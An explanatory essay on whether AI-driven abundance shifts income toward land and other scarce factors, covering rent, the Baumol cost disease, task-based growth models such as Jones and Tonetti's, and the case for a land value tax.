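# AI abundance, scarce goods and the land value tax

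## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A land value tax is a yearly tax on the value of a site, excluding buildings and other improvements. The French economist François Quesnay proposed a single tax on rent in the eighteenth century. The idea became a mass cause with Henry George's *Progress and Poverty* (1879), which sold an estimated two million copies worldwide, a figure that Frank Luther Mott, who studied best-sellers, found credible. Some people who think about artificial intelligence have lately come to support the tax. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes taxing companies and land because he thinks they will make up most of the value in an automated world. Lars Doucet of the Center for Land Economics, an American group that promotes the tax, reports in *Does Georgism Work? Five Years Later* (2026) that people with new AI fortunes are bidding up land in San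 Francisco and Seoul.

The argument is a chain of four claims:

1. AI makes cheap whatever machines can make. How far this goes depends on which tasks machines can take over, at what cost, and on how much work still needs a person. At the far end lies transformative AI, which Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, define as machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work.
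2. People spend what they save on things machines cannot multiply. This is a question about demand. When a price falls, buyers may keep the difference, or they may buy so much more that nothing is left over.
3. The owners of the scarce things collect the gain. To check this, one has to know what limits production once labour no longer does. Land is one candidate; computer chips, robots and energy are others.
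4. A tax on land recovers the gain without discouraging production. That takes a theory of who ends up poorer because of a tax, an estimate of how much rent there is, and a workable way to value sites.

The last claim can be true even if the others are false. If AI had no effect on land rents, a land tax might still be a good tax, but it would have no special connection to AI.

### Prices and affordability

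A money price is a number of dollars. A relative price is the price of one thing measured in units of another. Affordability compares a price with the buyer's means, in hours of work or as a share of income. Suppose a small flat rents for $1,000 a month, a laptop costs $1,000, and a tenant works 160 hours a month at $20 an hour. Some years later the flat rents for $2,000 a month, the laptop costs $200, and the wage is $50 an hour.

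| A month in the flat costs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| in money | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| in laptops | 1 | 10 |
| in hours of work | 50 | 40 |
| as a share of income | 31% | 25% |

The flat now costs ten times as many laptops as before, but a fifth fewer hours of work. The price of work that still needs human time can change in the same way, through what economists call the Baumol effect. So even if housing or land "will cost more", as forecast, every tenant could be better off, provided wages rise. A tenant still earning $20 an hour would need 100 hours' pay for the flat, or about 63% of income, even though its price in laptops is the same as for the tenant whose wage rose. If machines did nearly all the work, most people could no longer measure the flat's price in hours of work, only as a share of income.

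Cheap laptops do not by themselves send money towards land, either. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a general resource that people can consume directly or turn into the automated good. The total rent on the fixed good is then

rent = k × (total resources − spending on the automated good)

where k measures how much people want the fixed good relative to the general resource. Take k = 1, resources of 100 and spending of 40, so that rent is 60. Now let the unit cost of the automated good halve. If people buy one and a half times as much of it, spending falls to 30 and rent rises to 70. If they buy three times as much, spending rises to 60 and rent falls to 40.

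The exact formula assumes that people always divide what they have left between land and the general resource in the same proportion. The conclusion that total spending matters, rather than the unit price, looks more robust than the formula. It also suggests measuring whether households and firms spend more or less in total on what AI produces.

### Rent on a city plot

Economic rent is income above what it takes to bring an asset or activity into use, a narrower meaning than the everyday one of whatever a tenant pays. For example, a small block of flats on a plot near a city centre might bring in $50,000 a year. Upkeep, wear and a normal return on the building, meaning the risk-adjusted return an investor requires before putting money in, come to $40,000. If builders expected less than that, nobody would put up the next block. The remaining $10,000 is economic rent from the site, because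 the plot would still be there and be just as useful if the owner received only half of that amount, or none.

The plot is a fixed factor, an input whose supply is inelastic, meaning that its quantity does not respond to its price. The elasticity of supply is the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1% change in price. It is zero for the ground at that address and well above zero for flats, since higher rents make a taller block worth building.

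Land in general is plentiful, but location is fixed. In the first essay of his 2021 series, Doucet compares a vacant lot in San Francisco, listed at about $865 a square foot, with one in Gerlach, Nevada, at about half a cent. Nobody can make a second plot with the same jobs, customers and neighbours around it. But a new rail line can bring thousands of other plots within reach of the same jobs, which may lower the rent on the first plot without changing its size.

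A tax on the $40,000 makes building less attractive, while a tax on the $10,000 does not. *The dynamic of a tax on land value* (2025) bases the whole case for the tax on this distinction between rent and value that someone produces. Korinek and Lockwood say a standard lesson of tax theory is that taxing a fixed factor such as unimproved land distorts nothing, but they add that such taxes can raise only limited revenue in today's economy.

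### From rent to the price of land

Whoever buys a plot buys all its future rents at once. A dollar due later is worth less than a dollar now, because today's dollar can earn interest in the meantime. If the first year's rent is R, the interest rate is r, and buyers expect rent to grow at a rate g each year, the price they will pay is

P = R/(1+r) + R(1+g)/(1+r)² + R(1+g)²/(1+r)³ + … = R/(r − g)

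as long as g is below r. With rent of $10,000, interest of 5% and expected growth of 2%, the price is $10,000 ÷ 0.03, or about $333,000. If buyers come to expect growth of 4%, the price is $10,000 ÷ 0.01, or $1 million. It has tripled, and nobody is yet paying a cent more to use the plot. Franklin (1924), in *Land and Rent*, had both halves of this in words: rent determines the selling price and not the reverse, but buyers, above all in cities, also pay for the price they expect to get later. (A tax on land enters the same calculation and lowers the price.)

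Stories about AI and land often conflate rent with price. The basic-income advocate Scott Santens, in *The Land Dividend*, predicts that the very rich will put AI fortunes into real estate because they have more money than they can spend and want assets to buy. In the formula, this would mostly lower the return investors will accept. At 3% interest and 2% growth, the plot is again worth $1 million, though the rent is still $10,000. A well-paid engineer who outbids others for a home close to work instead raises the rent, which is what people pay to live there.

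Interest rates could also rise. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel expect rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%. At 20% interest and 2% growth, the plot is worth about $56,000, and its rent would have to rise sixfold to bring the price back to $333,000. Land prices might therefore fall during a boom that raises land rents, so they are a poor gauge of whether landowners are collecting the gains from AI.

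### Henry George's argument

George wanted to know why poverty persisted alongside progress. In the chapter *The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth* he starts from two premises: human wants have no limit, and producing anything takes land as well as labour. People therefore respond to a labour-saving invention by producing more, which takes more land, so cultivation spreads to poorer ground. Rents then rise, because the rent of a site is its advantage over the poorest land in use. In his example the poorest land in use yields 20. Inventions then save a tenth of the labour and capital that a given output requires, land yielding 18 becomes worth working, and rent rises by the difference of 2 while wages and interest stay the same. If machines did all the work, wages and interest would be nothing and "rent would take everything". George's remedy was "to appropriate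 rent by taxation". Owners would keep their titles and could sell or bequeath them, but the state would take nearly all the rent and abolish every other tax. He firmly opposed taxes on labour and capital, and in *Effects of the Remedy* he likens them to fines on people who work, save and build. Under his own tax, the owner of a vacant city lot would pay as much as the neighbour with a fine house.

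George believed that no link in his reasoning was weak, but his example of the land yielding 20 includes a concession. If there is enough land yielding 19 to employ the labour and capital that the inventions displace, cultivation stops there, and wages and interest get half the gain. The landowners' share therefore depends on how much land of nearly the same quality is available, which logic alone cannot settle. He also sets aside inventions that only a few people control. The holder of a patent or a railway line collects what he calls the returns of monopoly, and a dominant AI company would presumably do the same. Its extra profits would not reach landowners until competition forced its prices down.

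George assumes that people's wants are unlimited, and in his book this drives rent up. In Song's model, a large enough appetite for machine-made goods drives rent down, because making them absorbs resources that people would otherwise have spent on scarce goods. The results differ because everything in George's economy takes land to make, while Song's automated good takes none. Real data centres, factories and solar farms take some land, so the effect on rent depends heavily on how much they use.

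The sharpest modern disagreement with George comes from Trammell and Patel, who expect the owners of capital, rather than landowners, to receive nearly all income after full automation, because robots and computers will stay useful as they multiply. They estimate that natural resources, including land, bring in only about 5% of world income, though land-tax advocates use much higher figures. The price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of Montana pasture. Trammell and Patel also expect closeness to other people, which makes city land valuable, to matter less. They grant that the resource share would presumably reach 100%, which is also George's end point, once solar panels and robot factories filled the world, but they think this may be a long way off.

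Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, likewise conclude that the supply of physical capital, such as computing hardware and robots, will limit growth, and that capital's share of income will approach 100%. This is weaker evidence against George than it looks, because their model leaves out land and energy and so cannot show that capital, rather than land, would take most of the income.

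### Raising money and spending it

A land tax could help fund a universal basic income, a regular and unconditional payment to everyone, though people sometimes treat the two policies as rivals. Growiec and colleagues point out that an equal payment, taken alone, does not change the spread of incomes. Everyone's income rises by the same number of dollars, so the gaps stay the same in dollars, though they shrink in proportion to income. The effect on inequality therefore depends mainly on who pays.

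The effect of a tax also depends on how the government uses the revenue. Korinek and Lockwood note that a flat tax is not progressive by itself but becomes so once the government returns the money in equal payments. Under a 10% income tax, someone earning $20,000 pays $2,000 and someone earning $200,000 pays $20,000. If the government splits the $22,000 evenly, each receives $11,000, which leaves the first person $9,000 better off and the second $9,000 worse off.

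A fair comparison therefore pairs a source of revenue with a use for it, and changes one at a time. We can judge the tax by comparing a land tax with a capital tax that funds the same cash transfers. We can judge the spending by keeping the land tax and comparing cash transfers with another use, such as an income tax cut. Santens pairs the land tax with a basic income. George paired it with the abolition of other taxes, and in *Of the Changes That Would Be Wrought in Social Organization* he spends the surplus on public baths, libraries, museums and technical schools.

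How the government uses the revenue from a land value tax can matter as much to a household as the tax itself. A retired couple might have a small pension and a house on a site that would rent for $10,000 a year. A tax of 80% of the rent would cost them $8,000 a year. If the government used the revenue to pay every adult $3,000 a year, the couple would receive $6,000 and be $2,000 worse off. If it cut income tax instead, they would lose almost the full $8,000 because they pay little income tax, while a well-paid tenant who owns no land would get a tax cut.

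## Working out which prices rise when machines make other things cheap

Relative prices cannot all fall at once. If the price of a laptop falls from ten haircuts to two, a haircut costs five times as many laptops, although the barber works exactly as before. What becomes relatively more expensive, and who collects the higher price, depends on why it did not get cheap along with the rest. One reason, which economists understand especially well, is that some things take human time. William Baumol and William Bowen developed this idea while studying the finances of theatres and orchestras for *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966). Baumol then built a model around it in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), with two sectors that use only labour.

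### Two sectors, one wage

Suppose the two sectors are goods and care. At the start, an hour of work produces either one unit of goods or one hour of care. Factory workers then become able to make ten units an hour, while an hour of care still takes an hour of work. Competition between employers pushes the factory wage up to ten units an hour. Care homes have to pay the same or lose their staff to the factories, so the price of an hour of care rises from one unit of goods to ten, although it is still one hour's wage.

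More generally, let an hour of work yield a hours of care or b units of goods, let productivity in goods grow at a rate r, and let the wage be W. After t years,

cost of care ÷ cost of goods = (W/a) ÷ (W/(b·e^(rt))) = (b/a)·e^(rt)

The wage cancels out, so the relative price rises at the rate r whatever happens to money wages. The result requires wages in the two sectors to move together, which Baumol thought realistic in the long run because people change jobs.

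The argument also depends on productivity in care lagging, which Baumol explains by what people are buying. Someone who buys an air conditioner does not mind how many hours of work went into it, but parents judge a school partly by the size of its classes, and audiences do not want a horn quintet performed with less labour. Baumol saw this as a difference of degree, since technology can raise productivity in services too. The jet aeroplane, for instance, made lecturers who travel across the country more productive.

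Helland and Tabarrok (2019), in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, give figures for a similar case. Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14 took four players 40 minutes to perform in both 1826 and 2010. Between those years the average American production worker's hourly wage, adjusted for inflation, rose from $1.14 to $26.44. At those wages, the labour for one performance cost about $3 in 1826 and about 23 times as much, or $70, in 2010, but an average worker could earn that amount in 2.66 hours in either year.

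### Where the spending goes

A higher relative price does not tell us whether people will spend more on care in total. That depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which buyers shift the ratio of goods to care when the relative price changes by 1%. If σ is constant, spending on care divided by spending on goods changes in proportion to

(price of care ÷ price of goods)^(1 − σ)

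Suppose there are 100 hours of work available, and people at first split their spending evenly between goods and care. The table shows the effect of the tenfold rise in goods productivity for different values of σ. Because labour is the only cost, care's share of spending is also its share of the workforce.

| | Care's share of spending | Hours of care | Units of goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50% | 50 | 50 |
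| After, σ = 0 | 91% | 91 | 91 |
| After, σ = 0.5 | 76% | 76 | 240 |
| After, σ = 1 | 50% | 50 | 500 |
| After, σ = 2 | 9% | 9 | 909 |

When σ is below 1, the sector that did not improve takes a growing share of spending, even though people end up with more care as well as more goods. Baumol wrote that the output of such a sector tends to decline, and may vanish, unless demand for it is highly inelastic. But he proves only that its output falls relative to that of goods. In the case he works through, σ = 1, care drops to a tenth of the output of goods while the number of hours stays at 50. Care shrinks outright only if buyers readily replace it with goods. This has happened to some services. Baumol mentions stately homes, which became too expensive to run even for the wealthy, and Helland and Tabarrok point out that people used to be employed to do the work of dishwashers and lawnmowers.

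Growth slows as workers move into care. If people insist on a fixed ratio of care to goods (σ = 0), total output in Baumol's model grows at the rate of productivity growth in goods (r) multiplied by the share of workers still making goods. If r is 2% a year, the economy grows 1% a year when half the workforce makes goods, and less than 0.2% once 91% of it provides care.

The American economy has moved in this direction. Services made up about 60% of output and employment in 1950 and about 80% in 2018. Helland and Tabarrok cite a calculation by the economist Dietz Vollrath that the shift towards slow-improving industries cut productivity growth from 0.5% to 0.4% a year between 2000 and 2015. *Baumol's climate disease* (Wang, Liao and Tol, 2023) cites several studies that put σ between goods and services below 1. This doesn't mean the shift has left people worse off, since they are spending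 higher incomes on what they want more of. The shift also limits the Baumol effect, because once care makes up most of what people buy, its price can hardly rise faster than the average of all prices.

Computing is an example of the improving sector. Jones (2026) says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that he carries 100 million times more transistors in his pocket than he could have in the early 1970s. Yet information technology's share of American value added has fallen from just under 4.5% around 2000 to about 3%, because the price of computing fell faster than the quantity rose. Jones concludes that infinite software would make the country only about 2% richer, since software is about 2% of GDP and other tasks would limit output.

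By Song's condition, a falling share of spending on computing leaves more for things in fixed supply. AI's share of spending may not fall in the same way. Computers mostly became better at what they already did. If AI takes over work that people do now, its customers can pay for it with money they used to spend on wages, and its share of spending could grow even as each unit gets cheaper.

### American prices since 1950

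Helland and Tabarrok collected inflation-adjusted American prices from 1950 to 2016. Higher education became almost six times as expensive and schooling more than five times, while the prices of health care and professional services such as law and accounting more than tripled. Home appliances fell to about a seventh of their 1950 price. New cars halved in price, but repairing a car cost 75% more.

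Visual Capitalist's *Charted* (2026) has figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics for the years since. The right-hand column below shows each price divided by the index for all items, which almost doubled.

| | Price change, 2000 to September 2025 | Change relative to all items |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital services | +275% | +95% |
| College tuition and fees | +196% | +54% |
| Child care | +185% | +48% |
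| Medical care | +129% | +19% |
| Housing | +111% | +10% |
| Food and beverages | +104% | +6% |
| All items | +92% | 0% |
| New and used vehicles | +25% | −35% |
| Clothing | +2% | −47% |
| Computer software | −75% | −87% |
| Televisions | −98% | −99% |

The order is roughly what Baumol would have expected, but the gap between top and bottom is somewhat exaggerated. Government statisticians count a better picture as a lower price, so a drop of 98% does not mean that a $1,000 television now sells for $20. They do not adjust medical care in the same way, and Our World in Data's *Price changes in consumer goods and services in the United States* notes that some treatments have become cheaper after allowing for quality. Tuition is what students pay, which differs from what teaching costs. Between 2000 and 2015, students' share of the cost at public colleges rose from about 50% to nearly 75%,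 which would have raised their bills by about half even if the cost of teaching had not changed.

William Nordhaus ran a stricter test in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008). Using data for 1947 to 2002, he found that prices rose most in the industries where productivity grew least. Helland and Tabarrok got the same result for 139 American industries between 1987 and 2016, including services that are harder to measure. Part of the relationship may be a measurement error. Statisticians calculate an industry's real output by dividing its sales by its price index, so an index that rises too fast also makes productivity growth look too slow. But the error would have to be huge to explain the whole relationship. By the measure Helland and Tabarrok use, labour productivity in manufacturing grew about six times as much as in health, education and government services between 1950 and 2010.

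### Other reasons for dear hospitals, colleges and houses

In Baumol's model, the price of an hour of care rises exactly in line with wages. But American hospital and education prices have risen much faster than average hourly earnings since 2000, according to official data charted in Poleg's *Service and goods prices since 2000*. Something besides wages must also be raising these prices.

Helland and Tabarrok argue that prices rise in these sectors because their workers are expensive. The real incomes of doctors and nurses tripled between 1960 and 2016, while those of barbers and bus drivers barely rose. Over the same period, the number of doctors per person more than doubled. In the 139 industries, prices rose fastest where productivity growth was lowest and the share of graduates in the workforce was highest. Chip designers are expensive too, but each produces so much more than before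 that computers still get cheaper.

They also go through the usual suspects, and several do badly:

- Administrators took about 16% of spending at public colleges throughout 1980 to 2014. The share that went on running buildings and equipment, which is where climbing walls and other amenities should appear, fell from 9% to about 7%.
- Malpractice payments come to about $4 billion a year out of $3.3 trillion of health spending. Even a broad reform that also reduced defensive testing would save about 0.5%.
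- Better quality cannot explain the cost of schools. Spending per pupil doubled between 1980 and 2005 while the maths scores of 17-year-olds barely moved. In medicine quality clearly has improved, and it is much harder to say how much of the extra spending paid for it.
- Industries in which the four largest firms gained market share raised prices only slightly more than others, and the difference disappears without tobacco and petroleum.

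Their case against regulation as the cause of rising prices is weaker. They find almost no relationship between an industry's price rises and the growth of the rules that apply to it, but their index of regulation uses the text of federal rules. States and cities do most of the licensing of doctors and zoning of land, so the index would miss the rules most likely to matter here.

Helland and Tabarrok rely heavily on quantities. Americans have hired more teachers per pupil and more doctors per person even as schools and hospitals have become more expensive. If waste or red tape had driven up those costs, people should have bought less of both. By contrast, a new subway line in New York or Los Angeles costs two to ten times as much as one in other rich countries, and these cities make do with ageing infrastructure.

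But subsidies would also raise price and quantity together. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High*, accepts the factual claims but argues that government spending on health and education has greatly amplified the Baumol effect by raising demand for labour in those sectors, and therefore wages. This could not happen in Baumol's own model, where a subsidy for care would draw more workers from the factories at the going wage and leave the price unchanged. Caplan's argument works only if it is hard to increase the number of doctors and professors, because training takes years or because licences keep people out.

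The evidence is mixed. Teachers do not seem to earn much more than people with similar skills elsewhere, and most estimates put the effect of their unions on pay at only about 5%. Doctors' incomes, however, tripled while those of lawyers and vets roughly doubled, which could reflect a shortage specific to medicine. Another post on Econlib compares medicine as a whole with plastic surgery, whose price rose 32% while consumer prices rose 47%. Plastic surgeons' time is no easier to automate than other surgeons', so this seems to support the subsidy explanation, though one unusual branch of medicine is weak evidence. In *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, Kling favours subsidised demand and restricted supply as an explanation, but sees a problem with it, because health spending has risen at about the same rate in most rich countries. He adds that patients in most of them pay little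 out of their own pockets, so their policies may differ less than they appear to. The timing does not settle the matter either, because American health spending per person grew fastest in the 1960s, at 6.2% a year, when productivity was growing fast but Medicare and Medicaid also began.

Rising wages probably explain most of the increase in the cost of schooling and a good part of the increase in health care, where restricted entry and subsidies also seem to have raised costs. Housing is different because the cost of building a home, excluding land, has risen by only about 40% in real terms since 1950, according to Helland and Tabarrok. If a city's home prices have risen much more than that, builders' wages are not the main reason.

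### Who receives the higher price

When the price of care in Baumol's model rises from one unit of goods to ten, the whole increase goes to care workers as higher pay. Factory workers earn the same wage as care workers, so an hour of their work still buys as much care as before. For this reason, Helland and Tabarrok say that string quartets have become more expensive but not less affordable.

A price that rises because supply is fixed has no such link to wages. A plot near a hospital might rent for 50 units of goods a month, or 50 hours' work at the original wage. If incomes generally rise tenfold and people keep spending the same share on location, bidders push the rent up to 500 units. That is still 50 hours' work for a tenant whose wage rose tenfold, but 250 hours for one whose wage only doubled. The owner receives the extra 450 units without doing anything more.

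Real wages do not all rise together, so the comparison is less clean than in the model. A bus driver whose real pay has not changed since 1960 must now work about three times as long to earn what a doctor earns in an hour. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* discusses what to do when inequality grows and poorer people cannot afford certain personal services. If medical schools and licensing boards keep the number of doctors down, some of what patients pay is economic rent, even though doctors receive it as salary, and training more doctors would lower the price. Helland and Tabarrok suggest more broadly that adding skilled workers of any kind, even programmers and engineers, would make medical care cheaper, because hospitals compete with other employers for the same people.

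So one has to ask whether newcomers could supply something at the going rate, not just whether it is a service or its price has gone up. Newcomers could mostly do so for child care, but only slowly for surgery, and they could not supply another site next to the hospital.

### When machines can do the care as well

The Baumol effect depends on machines being unable to provide care. Helland and Tabarrok expect the effect to fade as machines become better substitutes for workers, and small examples of this substitution predate modern AI. Virginia Tech moved its introductory maths courses into a hall full of computers, where four instructors, none of them professors, teach 8,000 students a year, and more students pass than before.

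Now suppose machines can provide care that people find just as good, for one unit of goods an hour, and can do every other job as cheaply. No employer will pay a person more than one unit for an hour's work. The last column of the table shows this case, assuming that the economy as a whole is no poorer, so that the plot's rent stays at 500 units.

| | At the start | Machines improve goods only | Machines do care as well |
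|---|---|---|---|
| An hour's wage, in goods | 1 | 10 | at most 1 |
| An hour of care, in goods | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| A month's rent for the plot, in goods | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Hours of work to pay that rent | 50 | 50 | at least 500 |

Machines have replaced the carers, which has undone the rise in the price of care and the rise in wages that came with it. The rent is still high because the machines cannmake another plot beside the hospital. Someone who lives on wages would have to work at least 500 hours a month to pay it, which is not feasible in any job. The people who can still afford to live there are those who own the plot or enough of the machines.

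The figure of 500 is an assumption and could be too high or too low. The rent will be higher if the owners of the machines become much richer and want to live there. It will be lower if people spend so much on what machines produce that they have little left for location, or if cheap transport and construction let other plots compete with this one. The wage could also be higher than in the table. Some buyers may insist on a human nurse or a live quartet even when a machine performs as well, and Baumol's point that labour can be the product itself would then still apply. Human hours would be scarce in much the way that land is, except that almost every adult has some to sell. That would help a nurse more than a tax accountant, whose clients do not mind who files the return.

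## Judging how long human work stays scarce

In the care example, wages collapsed only once machines could do every job. As long as some necessary work needs people, that work can pay well, and a shortage of people to do it can hold back the whole economy. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, builds this idea into a growth model in which machines take over one task after another. Growth can explode in the model if machines do all the work of producing both goods and new ideas. Otherwise, the tasks that are hardest to improve limit growth.

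Their model takes the pace of automation as given and assumes that neither machines nor people get better at any particular task. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) drops both assumptions and fits a similar model to American data. It is the most detailed attempt so far to work out how fast the limits might disappear.

### An economy made of tasks

Leaving out a term for general efficiency, total output Y in this model is

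Y = (Σ aᵢ·Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of task i and the weights aᵢ, which add up to 1, reflect how important each task is. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and it is below 1. People or machines can do each task:

Yᵢ = mᵢ·Kᵢ + hᵢ·Lᵢ

In task i, each of the Kᵢ machines produces mᵢ units and each of the Lᵢ workers produces hᵢ. Machines can fully replace workers within a task, and firms use whichever costs less per unit. Extra output from one task only partly makes up for a shortage in another.

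Suppose a hospital has two equally important tasks, reading scans and treating patients, and σ is 0.5. If it does 100 units of each, its output is 100. Reading twice as many scans raises output to 133, and reading an unlimited number raises it to only 200, because the hospital still treats the same number of patients.

If every input earns what it adds to output, the share of income that goes to task i is

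sᵢ = aᵢ·(Yᵢ/Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

The exponent is negative when σ is below 1, so a task's share of income falls when its output grows faster than total output. Doubling the number of scans cuts their share of the hospital's income from 50% to 33%. With unlimited scans, all the income would go to whoever treats the patients.

Better machines therefore reduce capital's share of income when they improve at tasks they already do, and raise it when they take over new ones. In American private business, these effects have nearly cancelled out. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet capital's share rose only from 35% to 42%. This balance may not last. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), which models machines that improve as they gather data, concludes that when tasks are complements, the spread to new tasks outweighs the improvement at existing ones, so capital's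 share grows.

### Infinite software

Now let machines become infinitely productive at tasks that currently earn a share s of income, and keep everything else the same. An infinite number raised to a negative power is zero, so those tasks drop out of the sum, and

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s). With software at 2% of GDP, that factor is 1/0.98, or about 1.02, which gives Charles Jones's estimate of a 2% gain. The table shows the gain in output for other values.

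| σ | Software (2% of income) | A third of all income | Half of all income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |

The gain depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured directly, and would be infinite at σ = 1. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite estimates of how readily capital replaces labour, most of which lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and treat these as upper limits because the estimates include firms moving whole tasks from people to machines. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a later calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2.

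Keeping everything else the same also assumes that people whose work is automated do no other work. Suppose that cognitive work, other human work and capital each earn a third of income, the two groups of workers are equally large, and σ is 0.3. AI then does all the cognitive work and can do an unlimited amount of it.

| | Total output | Pay per worker in the remaining jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 |
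| After, displaced workers stay idle | 119 | 178 |
| After, displaced workers all move into the remaining jobs | 148 | 37 |

The last row is too gloomy because it assumes that there is no new investment and that no firm switches back to people where they have become cheaper than machines. But it shows that an essential task can still pay badly if enough people can do it, so the remaining workers gain from being a bottleneck only while others cannot easily join them.

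The same reasoning applies within a single job. Jones recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton recommended in 2016 that hospitals stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. Jones expects Uber drivers to fare worse, because AI can take over their whole job. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson add that the effect on pay depends on which tasks are automated. Accounting software took over the simple part of bookkeeping, so fewer people were qualified for the remaining work and pay rose. Inventory systems took over the hard part of warehouse work, so more people could do it and pay fell.

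### Seventy years of automation

To find out how much automation has contributed to growth, Jones and Tonetti study total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional labour and capital do not explain. In American private business it grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. They split it up as follows:

productivity growth = people's improvement + capital's share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

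People's improvement here means how much better workers get at a given task, together with any general gain in efficiency.

Official statistics do not record which tasks machines have taken over, so the two economists used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. It listed at least a hundred essential tasks for each industry and estimated how much of each task machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Concentrating workers on the tasks that were left would by itself have raised labour productivity by about 2.4% a year, slightly more than the 2.3% that the official data imply. The difference leaves −0.1% a year for improvement in people themselves. This is less odd than it sounds because the data already allow for rising education, and without a computer, a graduate today is probably not much better at inverting a matrix than a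 graduate in 1950 was. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

A firm switches to a machine when the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving. To measure this gain, Jones and Tonetti imagine that machines had improved at their historical pace but had never taken over a task that people still did in 1950. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth, and farming at least 28%.

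The 87% estimate is fragile, dropping to 57% at σ = 0.1. If machines took over tasks at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method could no longer show that freezing automation would have slowed growth much. The calculation also assumes that inventors would have improved the old machines just as quickly without any prospect of using them for something new. It seems safe to say that growth has depended on giving machines new tasks, as farmers did when combine harvesters replaced threshing by hand, but the share of growth that depended on this is very uncertain.

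### Slow growth, then very fast growth

The forecasts add a feedback loop. Part of output pays for research, research yields ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. Jones and Tonetti run this loop at two speeds:

- If machines keep improving as they have in private business as a whole, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at the old growth rate.
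- If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, their lead over people is 9.5 points a year. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Around 2060 income becomes infinite, unless some necessary tasks always need a person.

The equations produce infinite income when growth feeds on itself and no physical limit stops it. The fast case also begins with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate, so it describes an economy that has already departed from its historical growth rate. Jones presented slightly higher figures in May 2026, with growth in the fast case reaching 13% by 2040.

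The slow case is closer to an explosion than its numbers suggest. The strength of the feedback is roughly

(people's improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ current growth

and growth explodes if this is above 1. With people improving by 0.5% a year, an automation rate of 1.7%, σ at 0.3 and growth of 3%, it comes to 0.98. An automation rate of 1.8% would push it over the line. Even just below the line, growth in the model would eventually approach 19% a year, although getting there takes far longer than a century. The slow start is therefore a sturdier result than anything the model implies about the distant future.

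Who ends up with the income depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If machines can eventually do everything, capital's share of income rises to 100%. If 3% of tasks always need a person, capital's share eventually falls to zero and workers receive everything, because human work is the only thing in short supply. In an intermediate case, where the human tasks dwindle but never disappear, capital's share stays at about 36%. At the slow speed, growth is practically identical in all three cases for the next 75 years, so growth statistics would be almost no help in predicting which one was coming.

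Critics mostly think automation will go faster than Jones and Tonetti expect. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep looking after confused dementia patients at night, rewiring renovated buildings and running kindergarten classes for at least several more decades. Bayesian Investor expects machines to be better than people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. A low σ would still limit growth, but through a shortage of something like energy rather than human labour.

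Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to how the model treats innovation. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks, whereas real inventors have every reason to work on the bottlenecks, where the most money is. The model also doesn't separately represent AI that improves AI, or digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. Coey concedes that it is much easier to suggest such changes than to build them into a model. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues have built such a model and find that explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

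None of this refutes the task model, which also produces explosive growth if the automation rate is high enough. The dispute is over whether the past is a good guide to that rate. The industry data behind the estimates end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could do much office work. Jones reasonably replies that automation can spread slowly, since self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after driverless vehicles raced in the desert in 2005.

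### Programmers and freelancers

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI is very good at it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it. Jones makes the same point about mathematics, where computers invert matrices very quickly but people decide which matrix to invert. If we assume coding activity rose by the full 180%, the task formula fits these results if coding accounts for between a third and a half of the cost of a release, depending on σ.

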